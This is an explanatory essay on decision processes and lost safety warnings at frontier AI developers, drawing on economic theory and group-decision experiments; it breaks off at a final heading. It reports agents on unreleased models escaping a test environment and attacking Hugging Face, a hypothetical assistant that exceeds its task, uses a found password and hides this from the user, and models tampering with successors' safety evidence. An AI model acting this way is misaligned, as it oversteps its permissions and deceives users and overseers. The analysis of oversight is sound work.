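# Dissent, Optimism and Decision Processes in the Leadership of Frontier AI Developers

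## How frontier AI developers decide, and where a warning can be lost

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, which a nonprofit foundation controls, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei founded with other former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains models for its own apps and has published several for anyone to download. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and later folded into his rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Several Chinese companies also train competitive models.

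The leaders of frontier AI developers decide what to build and when to release it, and some of their employees regularly advise them to wait. Whether or not the advice is right, it can affect a decision only if it reaches the people who make it.

### Three decisions

The first decisions are about training. Leaders choose to start each run, and they choose every day whether to let it continue. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. These choices matter for safety because a model in training often has tools that let it execute code and sometimes reach a network. In July 2026, agents (models that act over many steps with little supervision) running on experimental, unreleased OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging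 Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold.

The next decision is whether employees may use the model for their own work. Customers can't use it yet, but it may gain access to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported of OpenAI in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a model working inside an AI company could also interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

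Public release is the decision that outsiders notice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

Most of the developers tie these decisions to a safety framework, a written policy that sets the safeguards each model capability requires before work continues. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them. In computer security, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown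 flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. When testers disagree about which level a model has reached, they may therefore also be disagreeing about whether its training can continue.

Frameworks change, and companies decide most of what goes in them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to match its practices to Californian and European legal requirements, and noted that its own framework includes practices beyond current law. By September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

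### The people involved

The chief executive usually makes the final decision. The head of research wants the training run to continue and competes for computing power. The head of product has a launch date and customers waiting. The safety team's main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's models. An internal review group reads the test results and makes a recommendation. The board oversees them all and can normally dismiss the chief executive. Investors rarely attend the meeting where a launch is decided, but they pay for the computing and expect a return. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public.

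In OpenAI's formal process, an advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it. In Anthropic's, the chief executive decides jointly with a designated officer and normally informs the board afterwards. At both companies, several people usually stand between the person who reads the logs and the person who can stop the launch.

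### One warning, five steps

For a warning to change a decision, someone must notice the danger, report it, get the report to the person who decides, and persuade that person to give it weight, and someone must then act on it. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of warnings would get through (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the steps are not independent, since an employee who expects to be ignored may never speak up.

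In a hypothetical case, Hanna tests models at a company that plans to release an office assistant in nine days. She reads the logs of 400 trial tasks and finds three in which the model searched folders outside its task, found a password, used it, and left this out of its summary to the user.

She noticed because she happened to read those logs; the automated monitor had flagged nothing. Such gaps occur in practice. OpenAI acknowledged that before its July incident it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the incident that agents had escaped their test environment.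 Better monitoring would help if staff missed the signs, but not if they saw them and ignored them.

Hanna now has to speak up. Researchers on organisations use the word voice for telling someone with power to act about a problem, doubt or proposal at work. The definition is deliberately wide, so it includes half-formed doubts and suggestions for a better test. Hanna hesitates because the three cases in 400 might come from a fault in her own set-up, and her colleagues have given up two weekends for the launch. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that AI researchers had long feared seeming "too alarmist" if they spoke publicly. He was describing public statements made from outside the companies, so his remark is weak evidence about what people tell their managers. Despite her doubts, Hanna writes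 to her manager.

Hanna's manager adds her finding to a sixty-page report. The head of the review group condenses the report to one page, which describes her three cases as "minor permission issues, fix in progress". Nobody has lied, but the chief executive still does not know that the model hid what it did. Written procedures can make it more or less likely that a warning is lost this way. At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a report for the advisory group, which then makes a recommendation to the leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive receives internal criticism of a risk report along with the report itself, so an objection has some chance of arriving in its author's own words. In the invented company, Hanna's manager sees the summary, objects, and sends the logs to the leadership.

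The chief executive reads them and has to decide how much they matter. Three in 400 is under one per cent, but at a million tasks a day it would mean 7,500 such episodes daily. The executive must weigh that against a rival's launch in the same week and the opinion of a head of research who thinks the fault is easy to patch. Actual executives face stronger pressures of this kind, including the argument that a company achieves little by stopping alone. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI has described its own pauses as a competitive disadvantage that it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An executive can take such arguments seriously in good faith,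 but they are also convenient for anyone who wanted to launch anyway.

Hanna's chief executive agrees with her and orders that the assistant have access only to the folders it needs. An engineer writes the restriction but leaves it switched off for existing trial customers. Nobody checks, and the product ships with the fault. The warning got through four steps but was lost at the last one, where the remaining work was dull and no one in particular was responsible for it.

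OpenAI has shortened the path from warning to decision for one class of danger. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at once. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the people who receive the warning also assess it and act on it. This arrangement suits events that a machine can detect during a run, but it does not help an employee who thinks the launch date is too early.

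### Silence, suppression and overruling

Hanna's warning could have failed in three ways that look alike from outside but call for different remedies. If she had kept the finding to herself, that would have been silence, which means holding back a relevant concern out of fear or because speaking seems useless. If her manager had forbidden her to report it, or the company had moved her to worse work for doing so, that would have been suppression, which means leaders or procedures preventing, punishing or bypassing cautious advice. If the chief executive had read the logs, thought about the 7,500 episodes and launched anyway, he would have overruled her, which means hearing cautious advice, weighing it and deciding against it. Overruling may be a bad decision, but it differs from suppression because the decision-maker has considered the advice.

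These distinctions are less clear in practice. OpenAI lets its leadership decide without the advisory group's participation, so that the group cannot block a decision by delay. A chief executive who used this power to release a model the day before the group was due to report would be bypassing its advice, though using it to halt a dangerous run in an emergency would not suppress anything. A leader may also hold a courteous meeting after he has made up his mind, and the minutes would look the same as those of a real hearing. To tell the two apart, it helps to know whether he could have stated the objection accurately, whether he gave reasons at the time, and how the adviser fared afterwards. Repeated overruling can also lead staff to stay silent, even when no one is punished, if they conclude that speaking up is a waste of effort.

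The outcome of a decision does not show whether the company gave warnings an honest hearing. Suppose a company makes ten launches, each after an honest hearing and each with a five per cent chance of serious trouble. The chance that at least one goes wrong is about 40 per cent. Whether five per cent was a tolerable risk is a separate question. A company can also ignore its safety team and be lucky. Hindsight distorts the picture further, because after an accident investigators can find the one memo that predicted it, while memos that predicted accidents that never happened stay in the files.

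Attorney General Rob Bonta of California, which is suing OpenAI, called the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth before safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He counts it as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state has yet to prove these allegations. Even if proven, 80 bad outcomes would justify a close look at how the company makes decisions, but a finding that it suppressed warnings would need evidence of who warned whom and what followed. According to the Attorney General of California, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is true, OpenAI's failure in the attack itself was a failure to notice it. The state also claims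 that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. That claim concerns earlier decisions, and whether OpenAI ignored advice when making them remains an open question.

### Optimism about models and optimism about safety

Overconfidence means expecting better results than the evidence warrants, or being surer of an estimate than its accuracy warrants. A research head shows the first kind if he expects a trouble-free launch after three troubled ones. He shows the second if he is "90 per cent sure" of each completion date but is right only six times in ten, even if half of the projects he got wrong finished early.

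An optimist at an AI company may believe that models will soon do remarkable things, that the company will be able to keep them safe when they do, or both. A leader who is wrong only about capability wastes money but has safeguards ready before they are needed. The worst combination is being right about capability and wrong about safety, because the company then has a powerful model and weak safeguards. Pessimism about capability can also do harm, since a team that expects a weak model will build a weak sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs tests. A leader can also believe that AI is dangerous and still be confident of handling the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, continued to build AI after writing in 2023 that it could "cause grievous harm to the world".

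The forecast about safety can also depend on the forecast about capability. OpenAI expects that its models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models, and infers that its safeguards will grow with the capabilities they have to contain. That inference requires the defending models to be trustworthy.

Much of the industry's confidence about safety rests on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting faults found in use. In an update for the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said that its staff monitor how people use the models, act against abuse, and pass what they learn to the teams that design safeguards. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared the wider effort to road safety, where better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars fit for general use. The case for this method is strong when faults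 are small and reversible, because millions of users will find faults that no test team would. The case is weaker when a single fault could do immediate and irreparable harm, and OpenAI concedes in its framework that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Iterative deployment is also little help with the two earlier decisions, since systems can cause harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came out of research, before any step of a public release.

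### Where the evidence comes from

No one has observed a large sample of these decisions from the inside, so most of the evidence is indirect. Economists have built formal models of why optimists end up in charge and why advisers hold back. Psychologists have run experiments on power, dissent and planning, which can isolate a cause but mostly involve people with little at stake. Other researchers have studied executives, employees and risk officers in ordinary firms. Public inquiries into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had access to memos and witnesses, but they cover only cases that ended badly. The evidence on AI companies themselves includes leaders' dated forecasts and promises, which anyone can compare with results, as well as sworn testimony, the companies' reports about themselves, accounts from current and former employees, and written rules. Companies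 and departing employees both have reasons to slant their accounts.

OpenAI dominates this record because it has had the most litigation, leaks and published reports. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, which led to years of competing accounts. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, described how two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled legal complaints, social media posts, press articles and open letters into one long dossier on the company. Much of this material had already appeared elsewhere, so treating the dossier and its sources as separate evidence would count the same material twice. No comparable file exists for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, which may be because they lose fewer warnings or because fewer people have sued them.

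Even at OpenAI, outsiders see little of how warnings are passed on within the company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

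## Theory: why optimists lead and advisers hold back

To build a formal model, an economist invents a small organisation with stated rules, specifies what each person in it wants and knows, and works out what they would do. The model can show that overoptimistic plans, timid advice and premature releases may come from honest and reasonably clever people, but not how often such failures happen in real companies.

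### Choosing the plan one overrates

Suppose a leader is choosing between five plans for a new model. Each would take twelve months, but she doesn't know that. Her staff estimate how long each would take. Their estimates are right on average, their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and a typical error (one standard deviation) is two months. She picks the plan with the shortest estimate.

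On average, the most attractive of five such estimates is about 1.16 standard deviations better than the truth. The chosen plan is therefore estimated to take about 9.7 months and overruns by 2.3, even though nobody deliberately understated the time needed. By choosing the plan that looked best, she also chose, on average, an estimate that was too optimistic. The gap is 0.56 standard deviations with two plans and 1.87 with twenty, so a company with more ideas to choose from should expect more disappointment. The effect shrinks when the plans differ greatly in real merit, because the plan that looks best is then usually the best one.

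Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, built a theory of optimism on this kind of selection. People in his theory start with different beliefs about which actions work, and each takes the action he thinks most likely to succeed. He is therefore more likely to pick an action whose chances he overrated than one whose chances he underrated. The leader in the twelve-month example could allow for this and mark down her favourite plan if she accepted that the five plans were probably much alike. People who start from different beliefs have no such reason to adjust, since each thinks his own starting point is correct and only an outsider sees the optimism.

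The same selection makes it harder to learn from results. A founder who gave his plan an 80 per cent chance, when an outsider would have said 50, will tend to put failure down to bad luck and success down to his own judgement. Van den Steen's *Skill or Luck?* (2002) adds that two partners' estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100 per cent. More data may not help. His *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (2011) showed that people who try to weigh evidence correctly still give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate. Their excess confidence in the final estimate tends to grow as they gather more data.

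Optimism can also come from the records people consult. In *Investment strategy and selection bias*, Jehiel (2018) considered investors who look up earlier projects that gave the same signal as the one they are considering, and invest if those projects made money on average. They can only look up projects that someone carried out. Suppose ten models earned the same reassuring score on a safety test. Their developers shelved five because of other worrying evidence and released the other five, four of which caused no trouble. A developer whose new model gets the same score will find a success rate of 80 per cent, although the shelved models would probably have done worse. AI companies are exposed to this error when they make release decisions, because nobody observes the harm that a cancelled release would have caused.

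Van den Steen's argument fits the founding of AI companies particularly well. Anyone who thought building frontier AI was hopeless or reckless could decline to start a company, so the founders are disproportionately optimists. Researchers have also measured overconfidence among chief executives of ordinary firms, and selection may explain part of it.

### Reporting what the boss already thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows why advice may drift towards a leader's opinion, even when the leader wants the truth. An optimistic leader may therefore not receive sober advice.

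*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the reasoning. A boss needs to know some number, such as the share of tasks in which a model breaks its rules. An employee can estimate it, and the estimate improves with effort. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own, and nobody will ever learn the true figure. The boss wants to reward careful work, but he can judge the employee's report only by how close it comes to his own estimate.

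This works only until the employee can find out what the boss thinks. Before then, her best way to match his rough estimate of the truth is to look for the truth herself. Suppose that Hanna, the tester in the earlier example, measures a failure rate of 3 per cent after hearing the chief executive tell a staff meeting that it is about 1 per cent. The closer her report comes to 1 per cent, the better he will think of her work. If she knows his exact figure, she need not run the tests. The chief executive then hears his own opinion repeated and mistakes it for independent confirmation.

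Prendergast found that a firm may do best without incentive contracts, because rewards that increase effort can also make employees less honest. Prendergast also found that the desire to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions.

Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this position ought to hide his opinion until the last moment and stop his staff from conferring, yet bosses with yes-men usually announce their views and encourage everyone to talk. The post suggests they do so because their own superiors also judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Even a chief executive has to impress investors and customers. AI leaders give public forecasts and launch dates, so their employees seldom have to guess what they think.

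The assumption that nobody ever learns the truth fits safety questions at an AI company better than capability questions. Benchmark results soon show who was right about a model's capability, and a leader can reward that person. But if Hanna's safety warning delays a launch and engineers repair the fault, nobody sees the harm she predicted, and her managers can judge her only by the delay. The theory therefore implies that staff will conform to the boss's opinion more about danger than about capability. Outside testers could reduce this pressure by giving the company independent findings to compare with her report.

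Advisers can distort their advice even when they don't fear the boss. In *Pandering to Persuade* by Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), an adviser knows more about several projects than the decision-maker does. He shares her preferences among the projects and disagrees only about the value of rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to her, he leans towards recommending the project that looks better, even if both of them would gain more from another. Similarly, a safety team that expects the company to refuse a new safeguard might propose an output filter that it can demonstrate in an afternoon, even when a slow rebuild of the test environment would protect the company more.

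### When everyone has heard the bad news

Prendergast's employees know the truth and report something else. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled an organisation whose members come to believe the cheerful version.

In Bénabou's model, the members of a group share a project and all see the same good or bad news about it. Each then decides whether to keep working on it, which takes effort. Thinking about the future gives them immediate pleasure or dread, so a member who explains away bad news stays hopeful for longer but risks working on something useless or harmful. Members can't simply believe what they like, because they know they tend to dismiss bad news and so place less trust in their memories of good news.

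Whether denial spreads or dies out depends on how one person's denial affects the others. If the project remains worth pursuing after bad news, stubbornly optimistic colleagues make the situation less painful and so easier to face. If persisting does damage, colleagues in denial make the true situation worse, which gives each member more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

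He gives an exact condition for the harmful case. Let q be the probability of good news, and let H and L be the project's value after good and bad news, with L below zero. Let w be the share of each member's result that depends on colleagues. For some strengths of hope and dread, both general realism and general denial can sustain themselves if

(1 − q)(H − L) < w(−L).

The left side reflects the ordinary temptation to believe good news, and the right side reflects the damage deluded colleagues would do. Suppose good news has a probability of 0.8, and the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad. The left side is then 4. If 70 per cent of each person's result depends on colleagues, the right side is 7, and the same people with the same evidence could settle into either realism or denial. At 30 per cent, the right side is 3, and only one pattern can last. Bénabou also found conditions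 under which a person working alone would always face the facts but a group of such people would always deny them.

Beliefs spread mostly downwards in a hierarchy. A manager's bad investment can put workers out of a job, while an overzealous worker does the manager little harm. The workers' outlook therefore depends heavily on whether the manager faces bad news, but the manager's outlook depends much less on whether the workers do. A realistic tester in the middle of a company has little power to make the people above more realistic.

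Bénabou expects collective denial most in ventures that use new and complex technology, are usually profitable and carry a small chance of disaster. Frontier developers fit this description closely. He also expects it where members have few ways to leave and depend heavily on one another's judgement. Enron's employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it, though they could have at nearly any point. AI researchers with large shareholdings have a similar stake. The comparison is weaker because they can usually find another job, but a new job would not protect them from a harm that reaches everyone.

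The assumption that everyone sees the same news fits AI companies less well, because a warning like Hanna's may never reach most of the staff. Bénabou's account is more useful for the period after an incident, when everyone at the company knows what happened and has to decide how to interpret it.

Bénabou's model also gives a reason to protect dissent in advance. In the harmful case, denial always lowers the group's expected welfare, measured before any news arrives. Once bad news arrives, though, everyone may prefer not to hear it, so nobody will want to create the protection then. An anonymous survey could help distinguish the two kinds of failure, because Prendergast's yes-men would admit their doubts in it, while Bénabou's believers would give the same hopeful answers as before.

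In Bénabou's account, shared optimism is good morale and can leave everyone better off when effort remains worthwhile even in bad times. He thinks a "can-do" temperament can help a young venture but endanger the same organisation once it has grown and the stakes are higher.

### Five developers, one release

A well-run company can still suffer from another company's mistake. Suppose five developers each have a similar model whose release would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41 per cent.

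*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can act alone on behalf of everyone. If each of N agents independently has probability p of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. This happens even though every agent in the model wants the common good and none is biased towards acting, because the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group.

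Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can share their evidence and reasoning. Each can also correct for the curse on its own. A careful bidder at an auction lowers her bid beforehand because winning would mean that everyone else valued the item less. Similarly, a developer can ask what the release would be worth if all its rivals had considered the same question and decided against it. In one of their examples, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four agents should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. The agents can also vote. A majority of the five developers would wrongly favour release less than 1 per cent of the time, because at least three would have to make the same mistake.

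The most doubtful assumption here is that the companies' errors are independent. Developers train similar systems, use many of the same tests and hire one another's staff. Suppose a shared blind spot leads all five to err in 5 per cent of cases, and separate mistakes bring each company's total error rate to 10 per cent. The chance of at least one wrongful release then falls from 41 to about 28 per cent, while the chance that a majority gets it wrong rises from 0.9 to about 5 per cent. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse but also make voting much less effective against it.

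The result of a vote also depends on who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the means because they thought the initiative was a bad idea. For example, a vote among frontier AI developers would leave out everyone who had decided not to become one.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a decision, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If five reviewers each hold a veto, and each independently rejects a sound release 10 per cent of the time, together they will block about 41 per cent of sound releases. This is a fair argument against giving out vetoes freely, but a company can listen to all five reviewers without giving each of them a veto.

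The main objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that strong pressure to conform may have made extra independence useful in the past. They also suggest including outsiders in the imagined vote, since many of them might have supported Ellsberg's disclosure. By the same reasoning, one can oppose a lone release and still defend an employee who warns the public about it.

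### Competing for first place

Real developers also want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, with more safety slowing it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its system causes no disaster equals its level of safety. Each team also has a level of "enmity", which measures how much it minds a rival winning safely. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

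Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.3 on the same scale as safety. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3, which is also its chance of a safe victory. If the follower lets the leader win, it values the outcome at s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The follower prefers to overtake if s exceeds 0.3/e, so that is the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5 the risk falls to 40 per cent, and with 0.3 or less the leader can be fully safe. If the teams are equally capable, any enmity drives safety to zero.

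Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger can rise when more teams compete and, more surprisingly, that it also rises when teams know about one another's capabilities. This complicates the advice to share evidence, because developers would need to share what they know about danger without revealing how close they are to winning. Tests for dangerous capabilities reveal a good deal about both.

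In the race model, there is one winner and one moment of risk. Actual developers release many AI systems, share a market and can lose customers through an accident, so they have more reason to be careful than the developers in the model do. The model fits better where leaders believe that the first company to reach some level of AI will gain a lasting advantage. In such a race, optimism about capability makes safety harder, because a leader who thinks the finish is near has more reason to hurry.

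### The case for confident leaders

*Leadership, Coordination, and Corporate Culture* (Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp, 2013) argues that a leader's confidence, which has so far looked like a drawback, can also help. A leader announces a strategy, and the staff do better if they all work towards it. New information then arrives. If the leader is likely to change course at every signal, staff will hedge and work towards different goals. A resolute leader, who gives extra weight to her first view, makes the strategy credible. But resoluteness also discourages staff from passing information up, so its value depends partly on how much they know.

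This argument suits decisions such as choosing a research direction or ordering computing equipment years in advance, but it fits release decisions poorly, because companies run final tests to obtain late information that could change the plan. Resoluteness also does not necessarily favour speed. If everyone expects the chief executive to keep a promise to halt, testers have more reason to look for the fault that would trigger the halt.

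Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, considers employees who make a decision on the organisation's behalf. He argues that a firm would prefer an employee who trusts his own information too much when a well-calibrated employee would respond to the information too weakly.

In one of Espitia's examples, a chief executive lets a manager set a subordinate's reward on a scale from 0 to 10. The chief executive wants to give a poor performer 0 and a good one 10, while the soft-hearted manager prefers 4 and 10. Good and poor performers are equally common, and the manager sees a sign of performance that is right 80 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated manager gives 5.2 after a bad sign and 8.8 after a good one, where the chief executive would give 2 and 8. The calibrated manager is therefore too generous by 3.2 points after a bad sign and 0.8 after a good one. An overconfident manager,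 who wrongly treats the sign as conclusive, gives 4 and 10, which is 2 points too generous each time. Espitia measures the loss as the square of the gap, so the overconfident manager causes a smaller average loss (4, against 5.44 for the calibrated manager).

His other example reverses the conclusion. The director of a nuclear plant and her risk manager agree on strong precautions when danger is high, but the manager wants fewer precautions than she does when danger looks low. She should prefer an underconfident manager, who will not cut precautions much after a reassuring reading. Safety testing at an AI company resembles the power plant more than the bonus decision. Espitia's theory also concerns employees making choices delegated to them, so it offers little support for overconfidence in a chief executive. And it measures success by what the director wants, so it is not a useful guide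 to safety if she wants too few precautions.

### Employing people who disagree

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, argued for keeping some disagreement inside a firm. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a project and an implementer carries it out. If both prefer the same project, the decision-maker can choose it and ignore contrary evidence, because the implementer will work hard anyway. If the implementer prefers a different project, he will work half-heartedly on hers unless he has reason to think it will succeed, so she has to pay more attention to the evidence. Because he knows this, he can also learn more from her choice about which project is likely to succeed. The drawback is that he is less motivated when the firm chooses a project he dislikes. The benefits of disagreement are most likely to outweigh this drawback when uncertainty is high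 and information is useful.

Both conditions hold at frontier developers, which also depend on the effort of scarce researchers. But the people who carry out a release are often engineers and product staff who want to launch. The launch may not require any work from a safety team that has doubts, in which case the team can't influence the chief executive by withholding effort. Requiring work from the team before release, such as a finished test report, would give its disagreement some of the influence that disagreement has in the model.

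Recruitment can remove disagreement. Bénabou describes a 2005 model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, which makes the firm easier to coordinate. If people who doubt an AI company's plans don't join, or join and later leave, its leaders will hear fewer objections each year even if they never silence anyone.

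## Experiments on power, dissent and planning

The yes-men in Prendergast's model distort their advice to please the boss. In laboratory experiments, groups lose important information even when there is no boss to please and everyone would gain from the right answer. Most of these experiments put students or paid volunteers into small teams, change one thing about some teams, chosen at random, and compare the results about an hour later.

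### Facts that only one person knows

Three reviewers have to advise a company whether to release a model now or wait a month. Ten equally important test findings bear on the decision. All three reviewers know the four findings that favour release, but each knows only two of the six that favour waiting. Each therefore sees four reasons to release and two to wait, and comes to the meeting in favour of release, although the full evidence favours waiting by six to four.

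Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group has the facts it needs, but no member can work out the best choice from their own share.

Discussion may not help. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any finding they know. A finding that all three know goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out, so it has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, chance of coming up. A finding that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. On average, 2.6 reasons to release and 1.8 reasons to wait come up. To change their mind, a reviewer would have to hear at least three of the four findings that were new to them, which has about an 8 per cent chance of happening. Even if reviewers mentioned 70 per cent of what they knew, that chance would be only 65 per cent.

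Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students descriptions of three invented candidates for student president. One candidate was the best when all the information was considered. When every member had read everything, 83 per cent of groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that no member saw all of the best candidate's merits, a design known as a hidden profile, about 18 per cent did.

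Many later experiments replicated the result. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information. It made no difference whether the groups talked face to face or through computers.

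Researchers design hidden-profile tasks so that the facts every group member knows point to the wrong answer. In a real company, the shared facts may often point to the right answer, and a meeting that dwells on them then does no harm. The meta-analysis therefore measures how badly groups do when they face a hidden profile, but not how often they face one. At an AI company, the risk is greatest when one tester has read logs that nobody else has opened.

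A group's beliefs about its task also affect how well it uses its information. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Stewart gave groups a murder mystery and divided the critical clues among the members. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, 67 per cent did so, compared with 35 per cent of those that believed the evidence was insufficient. The groups that believed they had enough evidence also spent more of their discussion on the critical clues. Release reviewers are more like the other groups, since nobody can promise them that their evidence contains a definite answer, and they may settle for exchanging opinions.

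Inviting more people to a discussion does not always help. Tausczik and Huang's *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles* found that, in online discussions with up to 32 participants, people in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups tended to share more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

### Leaders who feel powerful

A leader can make the loss of information worse by talking too much. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments in which some team leaders first wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone else, to make them feel powerful. The other leaders wrote about a trip to the supermarket or wrote nothing. The teams then climbed a simulated Mount Everest, solved a murder mystery or chose a chief financial officer. The last two tasks contained hidden profiles.

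| Task | Teams compared | Leader's share of the talking (ordinary / powerful) | Team's result (ordinary / powerful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest simulation | 20 | 19% / 33% | 76% / 59% of goals reached |
| Murder mystery | 24 | 33% / 42% | 75% / 25% of teams named the culprit |
| Choice of finance chief | 18 | 24% / 35% | 56% / 0% of teams chose the best candidate |

In the murder mystery experiment, the researchers ran another 24 teams in which the person who did the writing task had no "LEADER" badge. Teammates rated people who had written about power as slightly more domineering, with or without the badge. But without it, those people did not talk noticeably more than others, and their teams solved the case about as often as other teams. The damage apparently required both a leader who took over and teammates who let it happen because of the title.

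A simple remedy seemed to work in the third experiment. Some leaders read in an extra note that every team member had something unique to contribute and that hearing everyone's views could be critical. Between 50 and 60 per cent of their teams chose the best candidate, whether or not the leader had written about power.

These apparently enormous effects come from tiny samples. In the murder-mystery experiment, nine of twelve teams succeeded in one group and three of twelve in the other, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 85 percentage points. The evidence for the note is weaker still, because its influence on how power affected the teams' success was not statistically significant. In the Everest experiment, the powerful leaders also wrote about how their experience of power could guide them in the next day's teamwork, which comes close to an instruction to take charge.

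A further reason for caution is that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure and ended her employment in May 2025 after an internal investigation into her work, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The blog Data Colada had reported evidence of data tampering in four papers she co-wrote, which journals have since retracted. Gino maintains her innocence, as Fox News' *Harvard revokes professor's tenure in rare move amid data manipulation allegations* noted. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* is not one of the four, but her two co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's collaborators where their data came from, that she was involved in collecting the data for all three experiments. They gave the same answer for all four studies in the trio's 2012 paper on why powerful people ignore advice, so that paper is not independent confirmation.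 Many Co-Authors did not check the answers it received. Until other researchers repeat the three experiments with larger samples, they offer little more than a plausible account of how a leader silences a team.

### How far people move towards advice

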